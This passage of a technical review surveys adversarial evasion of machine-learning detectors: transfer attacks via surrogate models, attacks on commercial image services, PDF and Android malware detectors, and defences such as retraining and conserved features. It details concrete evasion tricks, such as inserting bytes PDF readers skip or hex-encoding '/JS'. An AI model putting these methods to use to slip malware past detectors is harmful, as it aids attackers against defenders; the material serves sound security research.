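The complex version is an exception to the rule that keeping training data secret gives little protection. Training a linear support vector machine has a single best solution, so an attacker with the defender's exact images and settings would reproduce the target itself and could cause the full 96% error. An attacker with other images of the same kind caused only 9%. But a defender shouldn't rely on this difference, because the simple surrogate raised the complex target's error to 28%, twice the error it caused in the simple target. The simple target was therefore still safer, even though it was easier to copy.

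Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, often had an error of around 50% on the digits, even with an attack budget of 1. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that tested whether a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, a change nobody would notice, and this changed the tree's decision.

The forests resisted attack much better on Android malware. The group used a public collection of about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious apps, described by the presence or absence of 5,000 features such as permissions and suspicious addresses. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app and remove none. Changing so few features is unlikely to change the output of most of the trees. The other findings from the digits also held, including the advantage of simple surrogates. Across pairs of models, the cosine correlated at 0.69 with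 the share of the full-knowledge success that the surrogate achieved.

The attacks on the website filter also changed only a few features, so that case resembles the apps more than the digits. Demontis and colleagues name decision trees among the models whose loss can change a lot from one training sample to the next. If an attacker trained a tree on a slightly different set of blacklisted pages, the tree's boxes might therefore be in somewhat different places. The attacker might then get fewer pages through than Xu and colleagues did with the real tree, though how many fewer is unknown.

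### When the attacker's data come from elsewhere

In these experiments, as in the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker and defender drew their training data at random from the same collection. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) object in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* that many transfer studies give the attacker even more, the defender's exact training set. They separately varied the share of training images and the share of classes (such as "dog" or "lorry") that the two models had in common. Classes can differ in practice; antivirus companies, for example, sort malware into different families.

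The experiments used four image collections. Each model learned half of the classes from half of the images, so that the overlap between surrogate and target could vary while the amount of training data stayed the same. Both models had the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers. The experiments measured an attack's success by the drop in the target's accuracy on the classes that both models had learned. If more overlap always helped the attacker, all the correlations in this table would be clearly positive.

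| Image collection | Correlation of success with shared images | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (larger photographs, 100 classes) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10 the attack even did better when the two training sets shared no images than when they were identical, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this. Some of the smaller correlations may be noise. The CIFAR-100 figures come from 25 combinations of overlap, and a correlation of −0.31 among 25 points could easily arise by chance. The attack could also change every pixel by 0.3, nearly a third of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1 as usual. Changes that large may do damage whatever the surrogate has learned.

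For a filter that only distinguishes harmful from harmless, the relevant column is the one on shared images. Its results are less strange than the paper's summary suggests, since two of the four correlations are strongly positive. The expected pattern also returned when the attack was modified to ignore a random selection of the surrogate's classes at each step, so that it could not depend on a class the target might lack. Success then rose steadily with the proportion of shared images and hardly depended on the classes. Having no shared images is still only a mild handicap for the attacker in this design, because the two halves come from the same collection.

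Richards and colleagues also trained both the target and the attacker's surrogate on generated attacks, a form of proactive training. Under attack, these targets did up to 5.9 percentage points worse than ordinary ones, and the loss was greatest when the two models shared few classes. They suggest that the target had been trained on attacks unlike those it later faced, much as a website filter trained on F1 failed against F2. However, training the surrogate the same way may have improved its attacks. The experiment can't separate the two effects, so it doesn't prove that the defender should have skipped the proactive training.

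In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker data from a different source. They collected photographs for three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women) once through Google and once through Bing, with 10,000 images in each set. They varied the dataset source, the model architecture and the balance between the two classes, which give DUMB its name. They trained 72 models and ran nearly 13,000 tests, with seven standard attacks and six simple alterations such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square.

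Architecture mattered most. Attacks did well when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if the images came from different search engines, but mostly failed when the architectures differed, even if the images came from the same place. An attacker who downloads the defender's exact data can therefore still do badly by training the wrong kind of network. Blurring and the other crude alterations, which need no surrogate, beat the standard attacks in 24–30% of comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed.

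The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues conclude that collecting one's own data can make attacks less effective, but they compare attacks from Bing to Google with attacks from Google to Bing. The sources are mismatched in both cases, so the comparison can't show how a mismatch affects attacks. They also report a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, although they describe the two sets of results for that task as almost overlapping. They seem to have meant the other task, men and women.

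Class balance may matter more for security. When one class made up only 20% of the training images, the attacker could easily disguise its members as the majority class, but the reverse was very hard. Harmful examples are usually the minority, so disguising them as harmless is usually the easier task. The website filter's training pages had the same ratio. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over from photographs to web pages, but a defender could test for it with little effort by changing the proportion of each class in the training data.

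### Attacks on commercial services

Commercial image classifiers are a harder test because the companies that sell them don't publish the architecture or training data. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked four of them, run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They trained their object-recognition surrogates on roughly 5,000 photographs in ten classes, a tiny fraction of what the companies have. They combined different surrogates with nine attack methods to get 180 settings, and altered the same 200 photographs in each, producing 36,000 altered images per task.

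An attacker who picked a setting at random would have made Google's service lose the correct label for 23.2% of the images, Baidu's for 19.3%, Amazon's for 7.1% and Alibaba's for 6.4%. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these numbers, because the test covered few classes and they had to decide by hand which of a service's many labels counted as correct. The rates may also include some photographs that the services would have mislabelled without any attack.

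The choice of attack made a large difference. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one big step along the surrogate's gradient, did about 12 percentage points better than a method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that works. This fits the advice of Demontis and colleagues to go well past the surrogate's boundary. Their advice to use simpler surrogates has less support. Mao and colleagues found that surrogates with fewer layers were not consistently better, and Alecci and colleagues report the same for models with fewer parameters. But Demontis and colleagues compared complexity only between models trained with the same algorithm, and related it to how stable the loss is, which can't be inferred from the number of layers. The two later studies therefore show that size is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate, but they leave the original claim mostly untested.

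These rates describe the services as they were by 2022 and can't be assumed to hold for the models the same companies run now. They still show that a surrogate trained on a few thousand public photographs can produce some working attacks on systems about which the attacker knows almost nothing. Success rates of 6–23% would frustrate an attacker who has only one chance, but they are high enough for a spammer who can send thousands of variants.

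### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

The cosine formula gives no reason for the gradients of separately trained models to line up in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to the data. By a feature they mean any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

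E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 on harmful inputs and −0.2 on harmless ones, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5 either way. Its agreement with the label is 0.2 without an attack and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 with one, so the attack makes it point to the wrong label on average. The number of links to well-known sites was a feature like this in the invented web filter. Harmless pages have more of these links, but anyone can add them to a page.

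Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a model will use non-robust features as well as robust ones. Two models trained on data from the same source will learn many of the same non-robust features, and an attack that manipulates those features will work on both models.

The main evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph in a training set imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so what a person could see in a picture no longer helped predict its label. A new model trained on these pictures still classified normal photographs with good accuracy when tested against the correct labels. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained information that helps a classifier recognise real cats, because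 the second model could not have learned this from a mere quirk of the first.

Others had attributed adversarial examples to accidents of the training sample, or to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where almost every input may lie close to a boundary. Accidents of the sample can't fully explain transfer, because attacks carried over between models that had no training examples in common. Such accidents do fit the results for the complex support vector machine quite well, since it was easy to fool when the attacker had full knowledge of it and hard to fool through a copy. High dimension may explain why every input has some small change that fools a given model, but it doesn't obviously explain why the same change would fool a second model.

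Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features are not the only cause, citing Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that don't use such features and from which a new model learns nothing general. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes how separate the two kinds of feature are, and argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. A simpler possible cause is that models are unreliable wherever examples are scarce. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, report that successful attacks often lie in these sparse regions. Two samples from one source will usually be sparse in the same places, so this too would give models trained on them shared weaknesses. The survey adds that most of this research tests only images, and that the theory mostly assumes very simple distributions.

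If the weakness comes from the distribution, training on fresh data from a new random starting point would give the defender little protection, even if both were kept secret. The defender would have to stop the model from using features that attackers can easily change, and accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, because those features help classify them.

### When hiding the rule hurts the defender

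*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that imperfect copies can hurt a defender who keeps the classifier secret. Strategic classification is the study of rules that people try to satisfy by changing their own features, as loan applicants do when they open extra credit cards to look more reliable. A bank can allow for this by making its rule stricter, but the usual way of working out how much stricter assumes that applicants know the rule. If the bank hides it, applicants estimate it from the results of people they know. In Germany, volunteers pooled their records to work out the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

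An invented example shows how keeping a classifier secret can cause errors. Applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, those above 50 will repay, and anyone can and will raise their score by just under 10 points to get a loan. The bank sets its threshold at 60. If it publishes the threshold, everyone between 50 and 60 moves up to 60 and gets a loan, nobody below 50 can reach it, and the bank makes no mistakes. If it keeps the threshold secret and applicants estimate it at 59, those between 50 and 59 move up only to 59, and those between 59 and 60 stay where they are because they think they already qualify. The bank then rejects everyone who started between 50 and 60, although all of them would have repaid.

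The real and estimated rules disagree about only 1% of scores, but the bank's error rate has risen by 10 percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues call this difference the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here err(f, f̂) is the bank's error rate when it applies rule f and people respond to their estimate f̂. The price can be large because people who change their features stop where they believe the boundary is, so a small mistake about its location affects all of them. It can also be small. For example, if applicants had guessed 61, only those between 50 and 51 would have lost out.

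The result assumes that applicants learn from examples that come from the same population and are labelled with the bank's real decisions. It also assumes that they choose from the same family of rules as the bank, and that everyone knows the cost of changing a feature. Finally, it assumes that the bank has prepared for applicants who know its rule exactly and does not know what applicants actually believe the rule to be. If the bank could predict their estimate, it could prepare for that estimate instead, and the ordinary theory would apply. Ghalme and colleagues also show that secrecy can help the bank.

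For evasion attacks, the effect of hiding the classifier depends mostly on who changes their features. In the loan example, the damage comes from good applicants who underestimate what the rule requires. A malicious page that makes the same mistake gets blocked, which is what the defender wants. If only attackers respond to the filter, hiding a given filter can never let more malicious pages through, because an attacker who knew the rule could use any disguise that works for one with only an estimate, with the same effort or less. The paper doesn't make this argument, but it follows from its definitions. The price of opacity can be positive for a filter only if honest people also adapt to it. For example, a shop may reword its newsletter to get past spam filters, and if it misjudges the rule slightly, its customers won't get the mail they signed up for.

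## PDF malware detectors: attack with partial knowledge, then retraining

PDFrate is an online service that scores PDF files for signs of malware. Its makers, Smutz and Stavrou, documented most of its design and published a list of the 10,000 training files, which anyone can download from the Contagio collection. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked the live service several times, varying what the attacker knew. Knowing the features accounted for most of the drop in malicious files' scores, and also having the training set lowered them by only another 5 to 9 percentage points.

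In later experiments on related detectors, retraining stopped nearly all attacks of the kind the defender had trained on. How well it stopped other kinds depended on whether the defender had trained on one particular attack or on a broad model of what attackers can change.

### Text that only the detector reads

PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". It uses 202 features, such as file size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. The documentation describes 135 of them.

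PDFrate computes the features by searching the raw bytes of the file for keywords, from beginning to end. A PDF reader starts at the end, where a short trailer points to a table of the file's objects, and then jumps to the objects it needs. An attacker can change the features by inserting text between the table and the trailer, because PDFrate counts this text but the reader skips it. Inserting "obj obj" into a file with five objects raises PDFrate's count to seven. Inserting a second author field with a three-letter name makes PDFrate record a length of three, because it tends to use the last author field it finds.

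With this trick Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 features freely and increase 33 others. They could not directly change the remaining two thirds of the features, and they did not know half of those. They concede that a defender who knows what to look for could easily detect the inserted text. An attacker could probably hide the changes by rewriting the file's existing content, but this would be more likely to break the file.

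### What the training set is worth

The attacks started from 100 malicious files in PDFrate's training set, 97 of which scored 100%. To represent an attacker without that set, Šrndić and Laskov collected a substitute of the same size, with malicious files from the scanning service VirusTotal and harmless ones from Google searches. The attacker prepared every file offline and submitted only the finished version to PDFrate, so its scores could not guide the attack.

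They used two methods. In a mimicry attack, the attacker copies the features of a harmless file onto a malicious one as far as possible. They did this with 30 harmless files for each malicious one and kept the version that scored lowest on a local copy of the detector. They also ran the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues, with its extra term for harmless files, against a surrogate support vector machine. The gradient attack needs a score that changes smoothly, so it does not work on a local random forest.

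| What the attacker knew | Median score after the gradient attack | Median score after mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 34% | 42% |
| Features and learning algorithm | not applicable | 37% |
| Features and training set | 29% | between 28% and 42% |
| Features, algorithm and training set | not applicable | 28% |

Two comparisons vary only whether the attacker has the training data. Having it lowered the median score from 37% to 28% for mimicry with the right algorithm, and from 34% to 29% for the gradient attack. Knowing the features alone had already lowered scores from nearly 100%. At a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files evaded detection in every case except mimicry with only the features.

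Even these 5 to 9 points probably overstate the value of having the defender's exact files. The substitute data came from a different source, and a support vector machine trained on them labelled only 61% of the Contagio files correctly. An attacker who obtained the training set therefore gained both the defender's exact examples and a sample from the right distribution. Other files from Contagio might have worked nearly as well, as they did in the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues.

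The training set was more useful for checking attacks in advance. When trained on the substitute data, the attacker's local random forest gave the disguised files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate's real score was 37%. With the real training data, the local estimate was 29% and the real score was 28%, even though the local copy lacked a third of the features and random forests involve a good deal of chance. An attacker with the training data therefore has a fair idea of which files will get through before sending any.

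Šrndić and Laskov conclude that designers who choose features by hand should keep a critical mass of them secret. Their results show that this share must be large, since the attack worked even though PDFrate had kept a third of its features secret.

### One round of vaccination

PDFrate's developers anticipated an attacker who replaces the values of the most informative features with random ones typical of harmless files. They proposed changing some of the malicious training files in the same way, a simple form of proactive training that Šrndić and Laskov call vaccination. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that vaccination works against the attack it imitates, but under their mimicry attack the vaccinated detector's accuracy fell below 10%. Vaccinating with mimicry files restored its accuracy. The website filters failed in the same way when the defender and the attacker used different algorithms.

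The imagined attack that the defender had prepared for was also barely possible. When Šrndić and Laskov carried it out on real files instead of lists of feature values, it had little effect, because they could change only five of the ten most informative features and each change also altered other features. The defender was unprepared for a different attack that the two researchers could carry out.

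Vaccination also happens only once. The attacker can respond to the retrained detector, and the defender has no examples of that response. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) cite PDFrate's vaccination as an example of one-shot retraining, which they say offers no significant robustness.

### Retraining until no new attack appears

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turn repeated retraining into a procedure with a guarantee. The defender needs a learning algorithm and a rule O(w, x) that predicts how the owner of malicious file x will change it in response to a classifier w. The procedure then runs as follows:

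1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For every malicious training example, work out the attacker's best response to that classifier.
3. Add each response that is not already in the data, labelled as malicious.
4. Retrain on the enlarged data and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when step 2 produces nothing new.

What the defender would like to minimise is the adversarial risk, the total loss after every attacker has responded:

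L_A(w) = Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ) over harmless files + Σ ℓ(w, O(w, xᵢ)) over malicious files + penalty(w)

Here ℓ is the loss on one file, and the penalty is the regularisation term. This is hard to minimise directly, because the attackers' responses change whenever w does. An earlier method that solved the problem exactly could handle only about 30 features. The retraining procedure minimises an ordinary training loss instead:

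L_N(w) = Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ) over harmless files + Σ ℓ(w, x′) over malicious files and all their collected disguises + penalty(w)

Li and colleagues prove that once the procedure has stopped,

min L_A ≤ L_N(w)

so the training loss is an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier of that type can achieve. The proof is short. Let w be the classifier from the last round. Since nothing new appeared in that round, every attacker's best response to w is already among the collected disguises. L_N(w) therefore contains every term of L_A(w), plus terms for disguises that no one would now use. Losses are never negative, so L_A(w) ≤ L_N(w), and the minimum of L_A can't be larger than L_A(w). The middle step is the useful one for a defender, because it limits the risk of the classifier they actually have.

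### An example with one feature

Suppose a detector uses only the number of fonts in a file. Two malicious files have 1 and 2 fonts, and three harmless ones have 7, 8 and 9. The detector blocks any file with fewer fonts than a threshold. Training sets that threshold halfway between the highest font count among the malicious files and the lowest among the harmless ones. The attacker adds as few fonts as it takes to get a file through, but gives up if that takes more than 4, because the effort would outweigh the benefit.

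| Round | Malicious examples (number of fonts) | Threshold | Attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 4.5 | Both files go to 5, at a cost of 4 and 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 5 | 6 | The second file goes to 6, at a cost of 4; the first would have to pay 5 and stays put |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5, 5, 6 | 6.5 | None, since reaching 7 would cost 6 and 5 |

The procedure stops at a threshold of 6.5, which classifies all the original files and all the disguises correctly. If the loss counts mistakes, L_N is zero apart from the penalty, so this attacker can't get anything past the detector. If the defender had retrained only once, the threshold would have been 6, and the second file would have evaded the detector.

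Now suppose evading the detector is actually worth 5 to the attacker. It is then worthwhile to increase the second file's font count to 7, and a detector with a threshold of 6.5 lets it pass. If the defender had used the right value from the start, the procedure would have added a malicious example with 7 fonts, the same number as one of the harmless files. Any threshold would then miss the disguised file or block the harmless one. The guarantee still holds, but it only limits the number of mistakes to at most one.

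### What the guarantee needs

For the bound to hold, the defender may add disguises but must never remove them or give them less weight, even if malicious examples come to outnumber harmless ones. The procedure must also run until nothing new appears, which is guaranteed only if the attacker has a finite number of possible responses. Li and colleagues report that this usually took 5 to 20 rounds. Finally, the prediction O must return the attacker's best response, which cannot be found efficiently for many types of classifier.

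When an exact answer is out of reach, they approximate it by picking features at random and changing each one in whatever way helps the attacker most, until no change helps. The search can get stuck at a response that is good but not the best, so they repeat it from several random starting points. If the search still fails with probability q for each of B malicious files, the bound on the number of mistakes holds with probability at least 1 − p after adding

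δ = Bq + (√(ln²p − 8Bq ln p) − ln p)/2

With 1,000 malicious files, a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, δ is about 19 mistakes. δ is small if the search rarely fails, but the defender has to estimate how often it fails.

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that O describes the real attacker. Li and Vorobeychik explicitly assume that the defender knows how attackers respond. The bound also covers only the training files. It does not cover new attack methods or malicious files unlike any in the training data.

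The experiments are more encouraging than these conditions suggest. On spam from the Enron email collection, retraining did nearly as well as the exact method with 30 features, and it also worked with 2,000. When nobody attacked, the retrained classifiers did about as well as ordinary ones. Li and colleagues also set O to a model of how volunteers had rewritten spam to get past a filter. The volunteers were much less effective than the automated attacks, and retraining with this model helped against the messages the volunteers had actually written.

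### A feature vector is not a file

In most of this work O changes a list of numbers. An attacker has to produce a file, and the two can differ widely. Šrndić and Laskov give an example in which the gradient attack asked for these values:

| Feature | Original file | Value the attack asked for | Value in the finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
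| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| End-of-object keywords | 11 | 918 | 465 |

Some of the requested feature values could not be met, such as a negative file size. The author's name came out 11 characters long because the attack also specified two lower-case letters, three digits, five other characters and one capital. The JavaScript keywords stayed because the method could only insert text. The researchers still generated the file, one feature at a time, hoping it would end up close enough to the requested values, and it usually did.

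Feature-space attacks can therefore be too strong, since they allow feature combinations that no file can have. They can also be too weak, since most limit or penalise the total change, while a real attacker can easily add thousands of useless objects.

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, avoid the problem by changing the files themselves. Their program, EvadeML, takes a malicious PDF and randomly deletes objects, inserts objects from a few harmless files, or replaces one object with another. It then opens every variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with an old version of Adobe's reader, to check that the malware still tries to contact the same internet addresses. The detector scores each variant. EvadeML discards the broken variants, makes further random changes to the most promising ones, and repeats this for up to 20 generations of 48 variants,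 so a single file can take nearly a thousand queries.

EvadeML needs to query the detector and see its scores, but it doesn't need the training data. Šrndić and Laskov's local copy of PDFrate gave almost the same median score as the real one, so an attacker with the training data could probably run much of the search on a local copy and send only the result to the real detector.

Xu, Qi and Evans ran EvadeML against local copies of PDFrate and SL2013, a support vector machine whose features are the paths to objects in a PDF's internal structure. They call SL2013 "Hidost", a name that later work uses for its successor. SL2013's developers had reported that the strongest mimicry attack they could think of raised the number of malicious files it missed from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. For each detector, EvadeML found variants of all 500 test files that evaded detection and stayed malicious, taking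 about a week for PDFrate and two days for SL2013 on one desktop computer.

For 155 of the 500 files, inserting one page from a harmless file was enough to get past PDFrate. The page added fonts. Malware authors rarely include text, so the forest had learned to treat a lack of fonts as a sign of malware.

### Training on vectors, testing on files

Retraining on EvadeML's output is slow because every variant has to run in a sandbox. Retraining on altered feature vectors is fast and suits the mathematical methods that most defences use. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this faster retraining protects against real malicious files.

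They used four detectors: SL2013, its successor Hidost, and two versions of PDFrate rebuilt as support vector machines. One version of PDFrate kept its numerical features, and the other recorded only whether each feature was zero. For each detector they ran the retraining procedure with EvadeML as the attacker, starting from 40 malicious files. They ran it again with an attacker who changes the feature vector x_M of a malicious file to

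minimise g(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²

where g is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look more malicious, and λ sets how much the attacker minds making changes. They then attacked every finished detector with EvadeML, using 100 malicious files that the retraining hadn't used. The table gives the percentage of files for which EvadeML failed. Its fourth column is for a modified feature-space method, described below.

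| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on feature vectors | Retrained on feature vectors with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFrate, numerical | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFrate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

EvadeML had previously evaded SL2013 every time, but SL2013 starts at 16% here because Tong and colleagues corrected a fault in how EvadeML computed the features. With only 100 test files, a gap of two or four points may be chance, but the gap between 62% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

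Retraining on feature vectors thus worked well for PDFrate but only partly for the two detectors that use structural paths. One plausible reason is that the imaginary attacker can make changes that malware can't, such as deleting the path /OpenAction/JS, which holds a script that runs when someone opens the file. The defender then trains the detector to block files that lack this script and may be harmless, so the detector learns to rely less on the parts that working malware needs.

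The fast method also produced more false positives. Tong and colleagues measure accuracy on unaltered files by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Hidost retrained on feature vectors kept an AUC above 99%, but at false-positive rates below 1%, which a detector needs for people to tolerate it, it caught noticeably fewer malicious files than before retraining.

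### Features that malware can't lose

Tong and colleagues address this by finding the conserved features, those that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. They take a working malicious PDF, delete one object at a time and run the rest in the sandbox. If the malware still works, that object's feature isn't conserved. For the remaining candidates, they replace each object with one from a harmless file and test again. A feature can be essential in one file and dispensable in another, so they combine the results across files and drop any feature that was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in.

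This left 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of the simplified PDFrate's 135. Most involve scripts, but they also include /Pages, which appears in harmless PDFs too. Ordinary statistical feature selection would therefore miss some of them. When Tong and colleagues used it to select 8 features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved features, and they had to select 510 to include all 8 conserved ones.

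A detector that uses only the conserved features resists EvadeML completely but is too inaccurate to use. At a false-positive rate of 4% it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Tong and colleagues therefore keep all the features in the detector and restrict the imaginary attacker, who must now

minimise g(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖², leaving every conserved feature as it is in x_M.

This change raised SL2013 from 62% to 87% and Hidost from 70% to 100%, and it recovered much of the performance lost at low false-positive rates. SL2013 still fell somewhat short of the version retrained on EvadeML.

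Tong and colleagues leave open how carefully the defender has to choose the conserved features. When they fixed only the ones that mention JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013 reached 100%, better than with the full list, but Hidost fell to 53%.

### Which retraining protects against other attacks

The ranking reversed when Tong and colleagues tried five other attacks on the hardened detectors. Based on the earlier figures alone, a defender with the resources to run the sandbox would have chosen to retrain on EvadeML.

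One of them, MalGAN, trains a neural network to add features to malicious files until a detector classifies them as benign. In most cases it got every file past the detectors that had resisted EvadeML, but it never got past the detectors retrained on feature vectors with conserved features held fixed. An improved version of the mimicry attack got most files past the numerical PDFrate retrained on EvadeML but had little success against the version retrained on feature vectors.

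EvadeML is a powerful attack, but it finds only some of the possible evasive PDFs, and the defender trains on those. A simulated attacker in feature space can change any feature, with a penalty for each change. This is less realistic but covers more of what real attackers might do. The mismatch that hurt vaccination and the website filters may therefore come from training on one narrow attack, and a broader attack model can reduce it.

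This result warrants caution because MalGAN produced only feature vectors, which nobody turned into PDFs. Tong and colleagues count it as a real attack since it only adds features, which someone could do by adding objects to a file. But a test in feature space favours a detector trained there.

Conserved features also depend on how the detector parses a file. The PDF standard lets an author write any character of a keyword as a code, so that "/JS" becomes "/#4a#53". PDF readers accept both, but the PDFrate copy recognised only the first. Tong and colleagues' attack on this fault got every file past a detector that used only the conserved features, because it could no longer detect the script that the malware still contained. The detector that had kept all its features and retrained with the conserved ones fixed still stopped 98% of the files, compared with about 30% for the numerical PDFrate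 retrained on EvadeML.

A reverse mimicry attack, which puts a malicious script into a harmless file, exposed a similar gap in SL2013 and Hidost. It placed scripts on paths so unusual that neither detector used them as features. Retraining can't make a detector respond to something it doesn't measure. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors of this type may be inherently hard to protect.

These tests are harder in one respect than the ones on the website filters, because EvadeML searched for weaknesses in each finished detector, whereas the website attacks targeted one tree at a time. Running EvadeML for more generations made little difference against the SL2013 that had been retrained on it. But EvadeML's changes are random, and Xu, Qi and Evans warn that surviving them doesn't prove a detector robust, because a skilled attacker can make changes that a random search would never find.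 None of the six attacks was designed by someone who had studied the retrained detectors in order to beat them.

### A detector from 2025

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) tries to improve the features themselves. Its detector translates a PDF's objects into a uniform intermediate language and uses a language model to turn each object into a list of numbers. A neural network then takes these lists and a graph of the references between objects as input. In the paper's own tests, the detector resisted the strongest attacks on working files every time, with a false-positive rate of 0.07%. According to the paper, earlier detectors of comparable robustness had a rate 71 times higher, or about 5%.

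If these figures hold up, the new detector would block about 700 of every million harmless files, compared with about 50,000 for the earlier ones. However, the new detector's accuracy fell from 99.93% to 96.62% on a second, extended dataset. Its perfect score also applies only to the attacks tested, as did SL2013's reported loss of two files in 5,000 before EvadeML.

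## Detectors retrained in rounds against attackers that learn

When a defender retrains a detector against the same attacker for many rounds, the attacker's success rate usually falls. The detector may have become robust, or it may only have learned to catch the kinds of attacks that attacker tends to use. The defender can find out which by freezing the detector and training a new attacker against it. This test is called a re-attack.

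Several experiments from 2026 retrained detectors in rounds, mostly against attackers that were trained models. Detectors trained on a wide range of attacks held up fairly well against new attackers who could make the same kinds of changes as the old ones, but did badly when the attacker could make changes that the defender had not trained on. In the clearest case, the attacker's success rate rose from 9% to 91%.

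### A policy that chooses when to submit

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker for Android malware by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and comes to favour the actions that earn more. The attacker learns a policy, a rule that picks the next action from the app's current state.

The attacker has a library of code fragments taken from harmless apps. Inserting a fragment adds features to the malware without removing any of the malware's original code. The researchers worked out in advance which features each fragment adds, so they could run the attacks on lists of features without rebuilding the apps.

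At each step the policy either submits the app to the detector or modifies it by inserting a fragment it chooses. The attempt ends when the detector labels the app harmless, or after 100 steps. The policy earns 100 points for evading the detector and loses 1 point for each detected submission and each inserted fragment. An attack that inserts five fragments and evades the detector on its second submission therefore earns 100 − 5 − 1 = 94 points.

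Suppose the current version gets through with probability p, and one more fragment would make success certain. Inserting the fragment first earns 99 points from here on. Submitting now earns 100 if it works and 98 if it fails, since a failure loses one point for the detection and one for the fragment. Submitting now therefore earns 100 − 2(1 − p) on average, which is more than 99 if p is above one half.

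In the main version of the attack, the policy learns on a surrogate detector trained on different apps from the target detector. It then attacks the target, using only its verdicts and submitting each app at most 20 times. When the surrogate and the target had the same design and features, 96.6% of the apps evaded the target, after 3.6 submissions on average. When the attacker modified the apps using only the surrogate and sent them to the target unchanged, 59.4% did. Across every combination of seven detector designs, three sets of features and two training years, the rates were 78.8% with feedback from the target and 43.3% without it.

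A policy can change the app again after a failed submission, so experiments that test only finished disguises can understate the threat from an attacker who has similar data and a few queries.

Learning accounts for only part of this success. A program that chose fragments and submitted at random got 59.4% of apps past the detectors across all the combinations. These rates also exclude undisguised malware that the detectors missed. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of the next year's malware before anyone attacked them, so the full false-negative rate under attack would be higher than the success rates.

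### Fifteen rounds of hardening

For proactive training, McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector, as a defender testing its own model would have. The policy no longer chooses when to submit. It checks the detector's score after every change and earns points for lowering it. Each of the 15 rounds has three steps:

1. Train a new policy against the current detector.
2. Collect every disguise that got through at any point while the policy was learning.
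3. Add these disguises to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrain the detector.

This resembles the retraining framework for PDF detectors, which stops when no new attacks appear. Here, the number of new disguises fell sharply after five rounds when every policy got the same amount of training. When that amount doubled every five rounds, new disguises kept appearing through all 15 rounds. A defender who sees no new attacks may therefore just have stopped training the attacker too early.

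The study compared this procedure with 15 rounds of retraining on an older attack, APG, which always inserts the fragment that lowers the score most. The table gives the average share of apps that got past seven detectors after retraining.

| Attack used for retraining | Success of the learned policy | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

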